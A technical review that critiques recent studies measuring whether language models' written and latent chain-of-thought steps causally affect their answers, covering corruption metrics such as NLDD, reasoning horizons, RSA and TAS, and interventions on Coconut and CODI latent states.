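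If the model has a 50 per cent chance of reaching 72, some next steps will raise that chance and others will lower it, but the changes must average to zero when each step is weighted by its probability. A large change after a step therefore means that the step resolved something that was still uncertain. This rule does not apply to a step written by the experimenter.

With 100 continuations and a true probability of 0.5, the estimated probability has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$. The standard error of the difference between two steps is about 0.07, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 could easily be chance.

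An answer distribution still describes only the output, so it cannot identify the hidden states responsible. To learn more, the experimenter could combine it with patching by leaving "30" in the text, replacing its hidden state with the one from the "32" run, and tracking the probabilities of 72 and 78 as the model writes the remaining steps. If the probability of 78 rises and stays high, the model is calculating from the altered state. If it rises and then falls, the altered state affects the answer at first, but the written 30 eventually has more influence.

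## One study examined in full: corrupted steps in three models

In a February 2026 study, Ye and colleagues recorded the change in the model's confidence, the directness of its path, an RSA score and the accuracy of a probe for each corrupted step in a set of traces. They also presented the study at ICLR's *Latent & Implicit Thinking* workshop. Their boldest claim is that written reasoning can affect a model's behaviour without altering the underlying trajectory.

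The study tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B is a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B specialises in programming, and Gemma-2-9B compresses its logits before turning them into probabilities. Each model worked on 100 problems from each of three tasks: Dyck-n, PrOntoQA and GSM8K. In Dyck-n, the model reads a string of brackets and names the next closing one. In PrOntoQA, it reads rules about invented creatures and decides whether a statement follows from them.

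For each problem, the researchers corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's confidence with its confidence on the clean trace. They repeated this for steps throughout the trace.

### A percentage fall in the margin

Their main measure is Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). It starts from the model's margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, divided by a constant $S$:

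$$M = \frac{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}}{S}$$

$S$ is the standard deviation of the model's logits on a set of clean traces. NLDD is the percentage by which the margin falls after the corruption:

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

In the egg problem, suppose the logits for 72 and 78 are 20 and 16 with the clean trace, and 18 and 17 with the corrupted one. If $S$ is 2, the margin falls from 2 to 0.5 and NLDD is 75. An NLDD above 100 means that the wrong answer now has a higher logit than the right one. A negative NLDD means that the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

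Dividing by $S$ does not affect NLDD, although Ye and colleagues present it as the step that makes different models comparable. Both margins are divided by the same $S$, so it cancels. Without the division, the margins in the example are 4 and 1, and NLDD is still 75.

The cancellation matters most for Gemma. Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same factor would leave NLDD unchanged, but Gemma compresses large logits more than small ones. Suppose a model has logits of 30 and 20 on the clean trace and 15 and 10 on the corrupted one. The margins are 10 and 5, so NLDD is 50. Replacing each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$ reduces the margins to 5.36 and 4.22, and NLDD drops to 21. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation assumes proportional compression. They say their data support this assumption but do not guarantee it.

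The study uses one $S$ for the whole dataset because scaling each problem separately would magnify noise in problems where the model has little confidence. Dividing by each problem's own clean margin also magnifies this noise. A problem with a clean margin of 0.05 logits and a fall of 1 logit gets an NLDD of 2,000, which would add 20 points to the average over 100 problems. The study excludes only problems with a standardised margin below 0.000001, which removes almost none. A few problems with small clean margins could explain why the intervals on GSM8K are so wide. The median, or the average fall divided by the average clean margin, would have been safer.

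### The results and their inconsistencies

The intervals below are 95 per cent bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating the average on 10,000 random resamples of the problems.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | NLDD (interval) | RSA | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Llama | 64.4% | 0.61 (−0.19 to 2.06) | 0.436 | 74.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 47.2% | 7.99 (5.85 to 9.41) | 0.481 | 81.1% |
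| | Gemma | 0.0% | 12.44 (9.76 to 14.60) | 0.422 | 82.0% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama | 100.0% | 20.63 (18.46 to 23.05) | 0.228 | 91.8% |
| | DeepSeek | 100.0% | 84.25 (82.00 to 85.73) | 0.176 | 91.7% |
| | Gemma | 99.0% | −52.48 (−57.98 to −46.54) | 0.254 | 91.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 100.0% | 96.66 (69.39 to 122.27) | 0.548 | 71.2% |
| | DeepSeek | 100.0% | 96.09 (72.20 to 118.70) | 0.560 | 81.8% |
| | Gemma | 100.0% | 61.46 (51.51 to 73.64) | 0.568 | 74.2% |

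Ye and colleagues place Llama and DeepSeek in a "faithful regime", in which the answer depends on the written steps. They place Gemma in an "anti-faithful" regime because its value on PrOntoQA is negative.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The main table gives bracket-task values of 3.0 for Llama and 9.5 for DeepSeek, but both lie outside the intervals in the appendix. Llama's appendix interval includes zero, so if the appendix is correct, there is no clear sign that this model, which is in the "faithful" group, uses the corrupted step at all on that task. The text also reverses the PrOntoQA values that both tables give for Llama and DeepSeek, so the error is probably in the text.

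The accuracies are harder to reconcile. Ye and colleagues state that every NLDD value comes from problems the model answered correctly with the clean trace. Gemma answered no bracket problem correctly, so it should have no NLDD for that task, yet the paper reports one with a fairly narrow interval. Accuracies of 64.4 and 47.2 per cent are also impossible with 100 problems, so those figures must come from a different number of problems or from an average of several measurements. On GSM8K, all three models scored 100 out of 100, which suggests that only solved problems entered the sample, since Mehrafarin and colleagues measured 84.6 per cent for the same Llama model on the full test.

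One possible explanation is that the study used "correct" in two senses. The accuracy column may count answers that a model wrote out in full, while the filter may only check whether the correct token had a higher logit than the wrong one. Gemma could then pass the filter on problems it did not answer in the expected form.

### The bracket task and the "mapping gap"

Gemma's result on brackets is the main evidence for what Ye and colleagues call the mapping gap. The model got every answer wrong, but a probe read task information from its states with 82 per cent accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma held the correct internal state but could not turn it into an answer.

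A score of exactly zero is suspicious. The example problem contains three kinds of bracket. Random guessing among the three would get about a third of the answers right, and the chance of missing all 100 would be about 2 in a billion billion, so something systematic must have gone wrong. Gemma may have named the wrong bracket by a consistent rule, or it may have begun with a phrase that the scoring program did not accept. The task limited outputs to 10 tokens, which leaves little room for an introduction before the answer. Reading a sample of Gemma's outputs would show which explanation is right. If the problem is the format, there is no gap between knowledge and answer to explain.

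Bracket traces contain sentences such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", so when the probe reads the depth correctly after one of them, the hidden state may only reflect the text the model has just processed. Depth is also not enough to answer the question, because a state can encode that three brackets are open without encoding the type of the innermost one, which must close next. The probe's 82 per cent score is hard to judge without the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

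The same distinction affects the corruption, which changed the depth but not the bracket. A model that uses the earlier sequence of brackets can still answer correctly despite the false count. This alone could explain why NLDD is at most 12.44 on the bracket task. Changing "Seen '{'" to "Seen '['" would be a fairer test, because the answer depends on which bracket was seen.

### When a false rule raises confidence

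On PrOntoQA, corrupting and shortening the trace increased Gemma's margin for the correct answer by about half. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma's answer is determined before it writes the steps, and that the steps then interfere with it. Gemma's NLDD is −22.9 for steps up to 11 and −120.2 for later steps. Weighting these figures by 11 and 5 steps gives −53.3, close to the overall value of −52.48 in the table.

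The trace strongly affects Gemma's confidence, but in an unexpected direction. In the last five steps, the edit more than doubled the margin. The researchers also write that the reasoning tokens have no effect on Gemma's prediction, but that cannot be right, because Gemma's NLDD would then be near zero.

A simple bias could explain that effect. The corruption turned a rule that begins with "Every" into one that begins with "No", which may push a model towards "False" regardless of the logic. The correct answer in the researchers' example problem is "False", and if many of the problems have that answer, the bias would raise the average margin. Reporting NLDD separately for problems whose answer is "True" would show whether this happened, because the bias would lower the margin there.

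The idea that Gemma has its answer in advance is also testable. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*) trained linear probes on the hidden states of instruction-tuned models at the last token before the trace. They report that these models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. The same probe on Gemma would show whether the answer is already readable at that point on PrOntoQA. The probe would also have to be run on Llama and DeepSeek, because all three models answered almost every problem correctly. If the answer were equally readable in all of them, early commitment could not explain why only Gemma's margin rose.

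### A reasoning horizon at 70 to 85 per cent

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon, $k^*$, as the step beyond which corruption has little or negative effect on the answer. They place it at 70 to 85 per cent of the trace in every task and suggest that developers could cut the last 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens. The horizons they report are listed below, with percentages calculated from the step counts in the same table.

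| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70 and 85 per cent. That range may come from their average, 82 per cent, but the individual values run from 63 to 100, so the average is poor evidence of a shared turning point. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps whose influence could have faded and nothing supports cutting the trace.

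The text also describes the GSM8K horizon as step 5 of 6, but the table has 8 steps. If there are 6 steps, the horizons of Llama and Gemma move to the very end, and only two of the nine values remain in the range.

Even a consistent horizon could come from the study's design. The researchers deleted everything after the corrupted step, so they removed most of the reasoning when the corruption came early and very little when it came late. NLDD would therefore fall towards the end even if the false numbers had no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that replacing the step and keeping the rest could avoid the problems of truncation.

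Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used a similar design and found the opposite pattern. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of worked solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, leaving the other two thirds intact. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97 per cent of the problems correctly when given the clean solution and 6 per cent when given only the question. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21 per cent.

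The solutions ended with a sentence of the form "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. Garcia describes the two figures as matched results on 300 problems, although the 76-point fall is identical to the one on the smaller set of 100. The difference is in any case far too large for that to explain it. In another test, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, with these accuracies for the same model:

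| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

A correct answer on the last line almost fully made up for corrupted reasoning, but a wrong one often led the model to a wrong answer even when the reasoning was correct. Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B followed a wrong last line 98 to 100 per cent of the time, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1 per cent of the time. The models Ye and colleagues used have 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, close to the size of the models that showed the strongest effect.

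An early corruption is harmless in Garcia's design because the correct answer remains at the end of the trace, whereas Ye and colleagues delete everything after the corrupted step, including that answer. This suggests another possible explanation for the horizon, which is that it may mark where the correct result first appears, since corrupting a later step leaves that result in the text. If a trace calculates 72 in its fifth step and restates it in its sixth, corrupting the sixth leaves a correct 72 for the model to copy. NLDD would then be near zero at the last step, as Ye and colleagues report for GSM8K. They could check this explanation by comparing each trace's horizon with the position of its first correct result.

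The most important position in a trace varied with the format, and early steps could matter more than late ones. Garcia built 60 problems whose early steps define the quantities and whose last steps do not restate the answer. Corrupting the first third of the steps cut a small Phi model's accuracy on these problems from 80 to 3 per cent, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70 per cent.

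Garcia recommends measuring a model's accuracy from the question alone before drawing conclusions from any corruption, because a model that doesn't need the trace will still answer correctly when the trace is corrupted. This control would be especially useful for the PrOntoQA results, since a model has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the answer to a true-or-false question.

A claim about position also needs a comparison within each trace, because some problems may be more fragile than others. In 1,733 cases, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares corrupting a flagged step, suspected of having no effect, with corrupting another step at most two places away. Corrupting the flagged steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while corrupting their neighbours lowered it by 2.0 points. On PrOntoQA, however, corrupting the flagged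 steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. A rule that identifies unimportant steps elsewhere can therefore fail on that task, which is another reason to doubt a horizon common to all three.

### Can behaviour change while the trajectory stays the same?

Ye and colleagues observe that, past the horizon, NLDD falls while their Trajectory Alignment Score (TAS), which measures directness, stays stable. They take this to suggest that reasoning affects behaviour without altering the underlying trajectory.

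Taken literally, the claim conflicts with how a transformer produces its answer. The logits are a function of the last layer's hidden state at the answer position. Leaving aside the final rescaling and Gemma's compression, the change in the margin before division by $S$ is

$$\Delta M = (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot \Delta h$$

where $w_{\text{correct}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two answers and $\Delta h$ is the change in the state. The state must therefore have moved by at least

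$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert \ge \frac{|\Delta M|}{\lVert w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}} \rVert}$$

If the margin falls by 3 logits and the difference between the two rows has length 2, the last state has moved by at least 1.5. A nonzero NLDD proves that some hidden state changed, so a geometric measure that shows no change in the same run has missed it.

TAS could have missed the corruption's effect for several reasons. The researchers recorded one state per step, at the step's last token and in the middle layer (layer 16 of 32 for Llama), but the state that determines the answer is at a later position and in the last layer. They also deleted the text after the corrupted step, so the edited run's recorded path can differ from the original only at its last point. A measure that reduces the whole path to one number will often change very little when one point moves, especially if the path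 is long.

The claim also rests on the wrong comparison. A stable TAS from step to step shows that directness changes little with position in the trace. Testing whether an edit alters the trajectory requires comparing the original and edited runs at the same step. Past the horizon, a low NLDD means that the corruption hardly affects the answer, so it would be unsurprising if the states there moved little. Evidence for the claim would have to come from steps where NLDD is high and the two runs still stay close together.

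TAS also isn't stable in all three models. In Llama it falls steadily over the course of the reasoning in every task. Ye and colleagues interpret this as progressive refinement, although directness tends to fall as a path gets longer, whatever the model is doing. In Gemma and DeepSeek, TAS barely changes. The researchers interpret the flat curve in Gemma, which they call anti-faithful, as a sign that its path is predetermined and its written reasoning has no influence. But DeepSeek, which they call faithful, has a similarly flat curve and the highest NLDD of the three on PrOntoQA, 84.25.

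A change in TAS or RSA after an edit would not by itself show that the model had used the step in its reasoning. The change would first have to exceed what a harmless paraphrase produces, and the results tables contain no RSA score for a paraphrase.

### RSA scores far below 1

The RSA results differ from the TAS results, with scores of only 0.18 to 0.57. These scores indicate considerable change, but without a paraphrase score, it is unknown how much of that change comes from the false content.

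The RSA scores also depend more on the task than on the model. All three PrOntoQA scores are between 0.18 and 0.25, while all three GSM8K scores are between 0.55 and 0.57. This is probably because GSM8K problems differ in subject matter, which keeps their hidden states apart, while PrOntoQA problems share a template and differ mainly in invented names, so a small shift can rearrange their states. Corruption reduced confidence most on GSM8K, where RSA is highest. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between RSA and NLDD is +0.33, but it would be negative if greater disruption of the states went with a greater loss of confidence. Within PrOntoQA and within GSM8K, models with lower RSA do have higher NLDD, as expected, but three models per task are too few to distinguish this from chance. Ye and colleagues say they also calculated intervals for RSA, but the table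 gives them only for NLDD.

The researchers describe RSA as stable across the horizon because most comparisons gave a p-value above 0.05. They call this a "representational echo without causal force", meaning that the model still tracks the task's logic but no longer uses it. However, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of stability. As a rough guide, a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 between two ordinary correlations, each from 100 independent cases, would just miss significance despite being a large change. To support stability, the researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The word "most" also implies that some comparisons did find a significant difference.

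The choice of layer adds further uncertainty. The researchers describe the variation between layers as small, at less than 0.2. But the highest and lowest RSA scores in the table are only 0.39 apart, so a variation of nearly 0.2 would be about half that range.

### Findings that hold up

On GSM8K, corrupting and shortening the trace lowered confidence in all three models, and no interval extends below 51.5. The models were evidently not computing these answers from the question alone with the same confidence they had with the intact trace. This result does not depend on $S$, the horizon or any measure of geometry. It does not show whether the models needed the steps to calculate the answer or to supply a result they could copy.

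On PrOntoQA, Llama and Gemma both answered almost every problem correctly, but the same kind of edit reduced Llama's margin by about a fifth and increased Gemma's by half. The intervals are narrow and far apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. This supports the more modest claim by Ye and colleagues that accuracy alone is not enough to determine how a model responds to its written reasoning.

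It is unclear how far these results generalize. Ye and colleagues note that two of their three tasks are synthetic and that they did not test larger models, other architectures or open-ended questions. They always took the most probable token, and random sampling might change the horizon. Their method also requires a trace with clearly separated steps, so applying it to freely written reasoning would first require a rule for dividing the text into steps.

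## Intervening when the reasoning itself is hidden

Some language models reason without writing out their intermediate steps. Between the question and the answer, they compute a short series of hidden states that nobody can read or edit as text. To find out whether these steps matter, a researcher has to change either the question or the hidden states.

### A vector in place of a word

An ordinary model takes each token it picks as its next input. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the token and uses the last-layer hidden state directly. CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, first passes the state through a small trained network $P$. If $z_k$ is the last-layer state that one latent step produces, the next input is

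$$e_{k+1} = z_k \;\text{ (Coconut)} \qquad\qquad e_{k+1} = P(z_k) \;\text{ (CODI)}$$

After a fixed number of these steps, six in most of the experiments below, the model returns to writing text.

Coconut's training starts with written reasoning traces and replaces the first step with a latent one, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. CODI trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the trace, while the student uses six latent steps. Training makes the student's hidden state just before the answer more similar to the teacher's.

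Looped models instead run the same layers over a state several times before producing a token. None of the intervention experiments below used a looped model. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) cite work by Wenquan Lu and colleagues in which probes gave inconsistent results on a looped model. Liang and Pan leave open whether their findings about CODI extend to such models.

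Coconut feeds each last-layer state back as the entire next input, without first converting it to a token. The arrows in $z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_6$ therefore show causation as well as order, and replacing one state can change every later one. Every run has the same number of steps, so measures of path shape need no correction for length.

The main disadvantage is that there is no obvious control, because nobody knows how to paraphrase a vector. The closest equivalent is the state the same model produces at the same step for a different question.

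### Overwriting a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treat the latent steps as variables in a causal model. Leaving out random terms, each step depends on the question $x$ and all earlier steps, and the answer $Y$ depends on the question and all the steps:

$$H_t = f_t(H_1, \dots, H_{t-1}, x) \qquad\qquad Y = g(H_1, \dots, H_T, x)$$

To test one step, they set $H_t$ to a vector of zeros, left the earlier steps unchanged and let the model recompute the later ones. The flip rate is the share of questions whose final answer changes. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a Llama 3 model (1 billion) and a Qwen3 model (4 billion).

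On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of their answers when they lost a single latent step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10 per cent. Some models were most sensitive to losing a middle step. Coconut generally changed its answer more often than CODI, and larger models changed theirs less often than small ones. Most answers stayed the same whichever step was lost, but the later steps still had access to the question and the remaining latent positions, and may have compensated for the loss.

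These models do not normally produce a vector of zeros. Li and colleagues compared it with five other replacements, such as the average state and added noise, in the CODI version of the Llama model. The pattern across steps was similar, although the weaker replacements changed fewer answers.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) found a much larger difference in another CODI version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this time on a logic task. Replacing all six states with zeros changed 36.9 per cent of the answers, while replacing them with the average state for each step changed 0.4 per cent and replacing them with noise of the original length changed 1.4 per cent. All three replacements remove what is specific to the question, so the zeros probably had most of their effect because they are so unlike the model's usual states. Flip rates measured with zeros may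 therefore overstate how much a model depends on its latent steps.

Larger models seem to depend little on their latent vectors. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all six latent vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors critical "causal hubs", but keeping the first vector prevented only about a fifth of the changes.

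### From one step to the next

The flip rate does not reveal how a disturbance travels. To measure that, Li and colleagues overwrite step $t$, let the model continue to a later step $s$ and make it answer there. They then compare its probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer with those of an undisturbed run stopped at the same step:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_s \,\Vert\, p_s^{\text{step } t \text{ overwritten}}\big)$$

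The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Six steps give 15 pairs of an earlier and a later step, five of them adjacent, so adjacent pairs would have a third of the total influence if it were spread evenly. In comparison models that wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, adjacent pairs had at least 60 per cent. In the latent models, adjacent pairs had markedly less, and more of the influence fell on the last two steps. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early step often went directly to the final step.

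Li and colleagues' measure can't establish their conclusion that influence often bypasses the intermediate steps, because the model recomputes all the steps after the one they overwrite. Suppose a change in step 1 alters step 2, which alters step 3, and so on, but the answer becomes sensitive to these differences only at step 6. Then $W_{1,6}$ is large and $W_{1,2}$ is small, even though the influence passed through every step. To detect a bypass, the experimenter would have to overwrite step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values.

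The comparison with written reasoning has a similar weakness. For the text models, Li and colleagues represent a step by the last-layer state at its final token. If they also replaced the state at that layer, the change could affect later steps only by altering the next token, whereas in a latent model the whole changed state enters the next pass. Part of the difference between the two patterns could then come from the intervention.

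Liang and Pan could trace the route more directly because they trained a small three-layer CODI model on problems whose intermediate results are known. Each problem is a list of numbers. The model multiplies the running result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the list 4, 6, 9, it gets 4 × 6 + 1 = 25, then 25 × 9 + 1 = 226, which leaves 26.

In problems of this length, the intermediate result (25 in the example) was readable at all six latent steps, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second number in the question and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time.

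| State restored at | Share of answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps, after layer 2 | 100% |
| Latent step 1 | about 80% |
| Latent step 2, earlier layers | about 70% |
| Later latent steps | 0% |

When they changed the last number instead, restoring the latent steps never helped, but restoring the state at the answer position after layer 2 recovered every answer. The model evidently took the 9 straight from the question and combined it with the 25 when it answered, not during the latent steps.

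The later latent steps contained the 25, yet restoring them did nothing. In another test, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any latent step or to the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Letting it attend to just one of the first four steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Steps 3 and 4 therefore held copies that the model could use. Restoring one of them may have failed because steps 1 and 2 still held the wrong value, and the answer position could attend to those too.

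### What six steps can hold

The step-by-step pattern did not hold on longer problems. Both intermediate results were readable with three multiplications, but usually only the last one or two were readable with four or more, even with 31. Giving the model anywhere from 1 to 20 latent steps did not produce a longer chain.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the task lets a model discard. If the multiplier shares a factor $d$ with the modulus $m$ (50 in the example), then $d$ different running results lead to the same next result. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so about 59 per cent of the multiplications merge some earlier results. After many multiplications, the early numbers hardly matter, and the model can do well with the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier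 ones.

A prime modulus such as 41 removes this help, because multiplication never merges different possibilities. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate result could no longer be read from the latent steps. Results were similar on a task built from lookup tables instead of arithmetic. The explanation fits well, but the trace vanished in models that were failing at the task, so the experiment can't show what a successful model's latent steps would have looked like.

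### Do the steps settle?

If each latent step feeds the next, the series might converge on a fixed point, a state that the model would map back to itself. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, looked for signs of this in GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, using the six latent states for each of 8,792 GSM8K problems. They measured the size of each move, the angle between successive moves and a stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent:

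$$\lambda(t) = \ln \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

This value stayed negative or near zero in CODI, which Duraipandian and colleagues call a stable attractor. It rose sharply at the third step in Coconut, which they call an unstable, expanding system. They interpret the rise as the model exploring several lines of reasoning.

But $\lambda(t)$ compares two moves within one run, while a Lyapunov exponent compares two runs that start close together. Two runs could both make longer and longer moves while staying the same distance apart. A single short move also affects $\lambda$ twice. If three moves have lengths 10, 4 and 10, $\lambda$ is −0.92 and then +0.92. Coconut's moves did become shorter between the second and third latent states, which Duraipandian and colleagues describe as possible premature convergence. The later "exploration" may only be a return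 to normal length.

The evidence for an attractor in CODI is also weak. The moves between its hidden states stayed about the same length and mostly reversed direction from one step to the next, but states scattered at random around a fixed centre would do the same without ever settling. The models always stopped after six steps, so we don't know whether the states would have converged. Chang and colleagues also trained a small network to give each state an "energy" that falls along the chain, and it fell at every step in 99.0 per cent of chains. This is weak support too, because they trained the network to produce this result and it may only have learned to recognise the step number.

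Duraipandian and colleagues tested sensitivity more directly by adding noise to the input embeddings and measuring how far the latent state vectors moved relative to their length. They report results for versions of Coconut and CODI trained with SIM-CoT, a method that ties each latent step to a written one. At the two lower noise levels, the states moved farther on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. Coconut's relative movement was larger than CODI's at every noise level, partly because its state vectors are shorter.

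Little else separated correct from incorrect runs. In a two-dimensional projection of Coconut's states, the average paths for the two groups nearly overlapped. The results on path length are inconsistent. According to the paper's discussion, shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but in its appendix, paths are slightly longer for correct answers in both models.

Latent steps might also keep several answers open at once. Li and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA for which repeated runs of the same model disagreed. At each step, they measured competition between the two answers by taking the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When they scored the answers with the model's usual answer format, one dominated from early on. A separate readout of the hidden states favoured neither answer strongly until the last step. Li and colleagues conclude that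 the states keep an alternative available after the output has begun to favour one answer. However, a readout that finds no information in a state also gives both answers a probability near 0.5, so a high value on this measure could mean that the state holds both answers or neither.

### Two-way choices: the latent steps lose their influence

These studies all examined finished models, but Jin and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and tested each one. Their main task was ProsQA, which requires a model to follow a chain of statements. In a simplified example, the model is given "Rex is a dap. Every dap is a lorn. Every lorn is a fenk." and must answer "Is Rex a fenk or a mip?" Changing "Every lorn is a fenk" to "Every lorn is a mip" changes the correct answer. They made such an edit in 405 of 500 problems and used a search program to confirm each new answer.

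They then measured how often a model that had solved the original problem also gave the new answer to the edited one. A GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning did so in 72.5 per cent of cases. The rate was 16.6 per cent for Coconut and 3.8 per cent for CODI, which is close to the 0.3 per cent for a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Yet Coconut was more accurate on the original problems than the model that wrote out its reasoning, with 96.5 per cent correct against 75.6 per cent.

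Training checkpoints show when Coconut stopped following the edits. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when random noise of the same length replaced all the latent states.

| Epoch | Latent steps | Accuracy | Follows the edit | Changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 38% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28% | 3.8% |
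| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 17% | 0.0% |

The largest drop came when training replaced a third written step. Two more training runs showed similar drops, and the effect was greatest on problems with exactly three steps, which now had no written reasoning left. When Jin and colleagues delayed this replacement by six epochs, the drop came six epochs later.

Jin and colleagues describe the decline in the last column as the internal counterpart of the change in behaviour. The two do fall together over the whole of training, but the effect of noise barely changed from epoch 15 to 16, when the model's tendency to follow the edit dropped most sharply. On the 68 problems where the model stopped following the edit at that point, noise weakened its preference for its answer much less at epoch 16 than at epoch 15. But the effect of noise also halved on problems where the model still followed the edit at both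 epoch 15 and the end of training.

Another control, which swapped latent states between the original and edited problems, suggests a different explanation. Swapping all the states changed only two of 2,430 answers. These trials included epoch 15, when the model still followed most edits. Even then, the latent states seem not to have carried the answer, so the model was probably following the edits through the question and the remaining written steps. It lost most of this ability once the last written steps were gone.

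The model trained without reasoning solved 80.2 per cent of the problems and almost never followed an edit, so the questions must contain some cue to the original answer that the edits leave in place. Coconut may have learned to rely on a similar cue to reach its 96.5 per cent accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that the finished model still answered 96.8 per cent of problems correctly after an edit that left the right answer unchanged. Edits in general therefore did not disrupt its answers, but a model that ignored every edit would score just as well.

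Changes to the training partly helped. One version also required each latent state to predict the first token of the concept reached in the written step it replaced. This raised the share of edits the final model followed from 10 to 30 per cent, and its accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent. Another version kept mixing in examples with some written steps throughout training. This made no difference when all the reasoning was latent, but when the model used only two latent steps and wrote the rest, it followed 53 per cent of the edits instead of 10.

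### Open-ended answers: the influence grows

Jin and colleagues then trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one where the model chose between the right number and a wrong one, and one where it wrote the number itself. They replaced all the latent states with either noise or the states from another question, and counted how many answers changed.

| | Noise, epoch 4 | Noise, epoch 25 | Other question, epoch 4 | Other question, epoch 25 |
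|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 31.6% | 10.1% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Open answer | 64.1% | 87.4% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

Fewer answers can change when there are only two choices, because a model reduced to guessing would still give its old answer half the time. That could explain a gap between the rows, but not why their values move in opposite directions. The fall in the first row is more surprising because training also moved more of the reasoning into latent steps in both versions, increasing the latent positions from two to six.

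By the end, the latent steps contributed little to the two-choice model's accuracy. Setting them all to zero preserved 91.9 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 18.0 per cent of its wrong ones. Because the model's accuracy was about 87 per cent, the net loss was less than five percentage points. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on this version (86.8 to 82.8 per cent), where its latent reasoning mattered least, but did worse on the open-ended version (35.6 to 44.6 per cent).

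The answer format may not be the only cause. Jin and colleagues trained the two models separately, once each. Some of the wrong choices were intermediate results from the solution or slightly altered versions of the right number, and a model could learn to spot these without solving the problem.

The result for open answers also seems to conflict with that of Chang and colleagues, who removed every latent vector and changed only a tenth of the answers. Their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, against 124 million for GPT-2, and may have been able to work out most answers within a single pass. Li and colleagues also found that larger models' answers changed less often, as did Lanham and colleagues with written traces. The type of intervention could also explain the conflict, because replacing a vector with noise, unlike removing it, gives the model misleading input. Separating the two explanations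 would require making the same replacement in models of several sizes.

### A step that can be steered may still be unused

Chang and colleagues found that small edits to latent vectors can change the answer, and they argue from this that the vectors guide the reasoning. Turning an early latent vector slightly towards one associated with the answer changed 21.5 per cent of the answers and made the target answer 2.3 times as likely. Moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1 per cent and made the target answer 2.8 times as likely.

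A small, targeted edit to one vector changed more than twice as many answers as removing all six vectors. This is good evidence that the later computation responds to the vector's contents, but weak evidence that the model normally relies on them. The experimenters used the answer to choose the direction of the edit, and editing almost any input to a network in a direction chosen that way could probably change its output.

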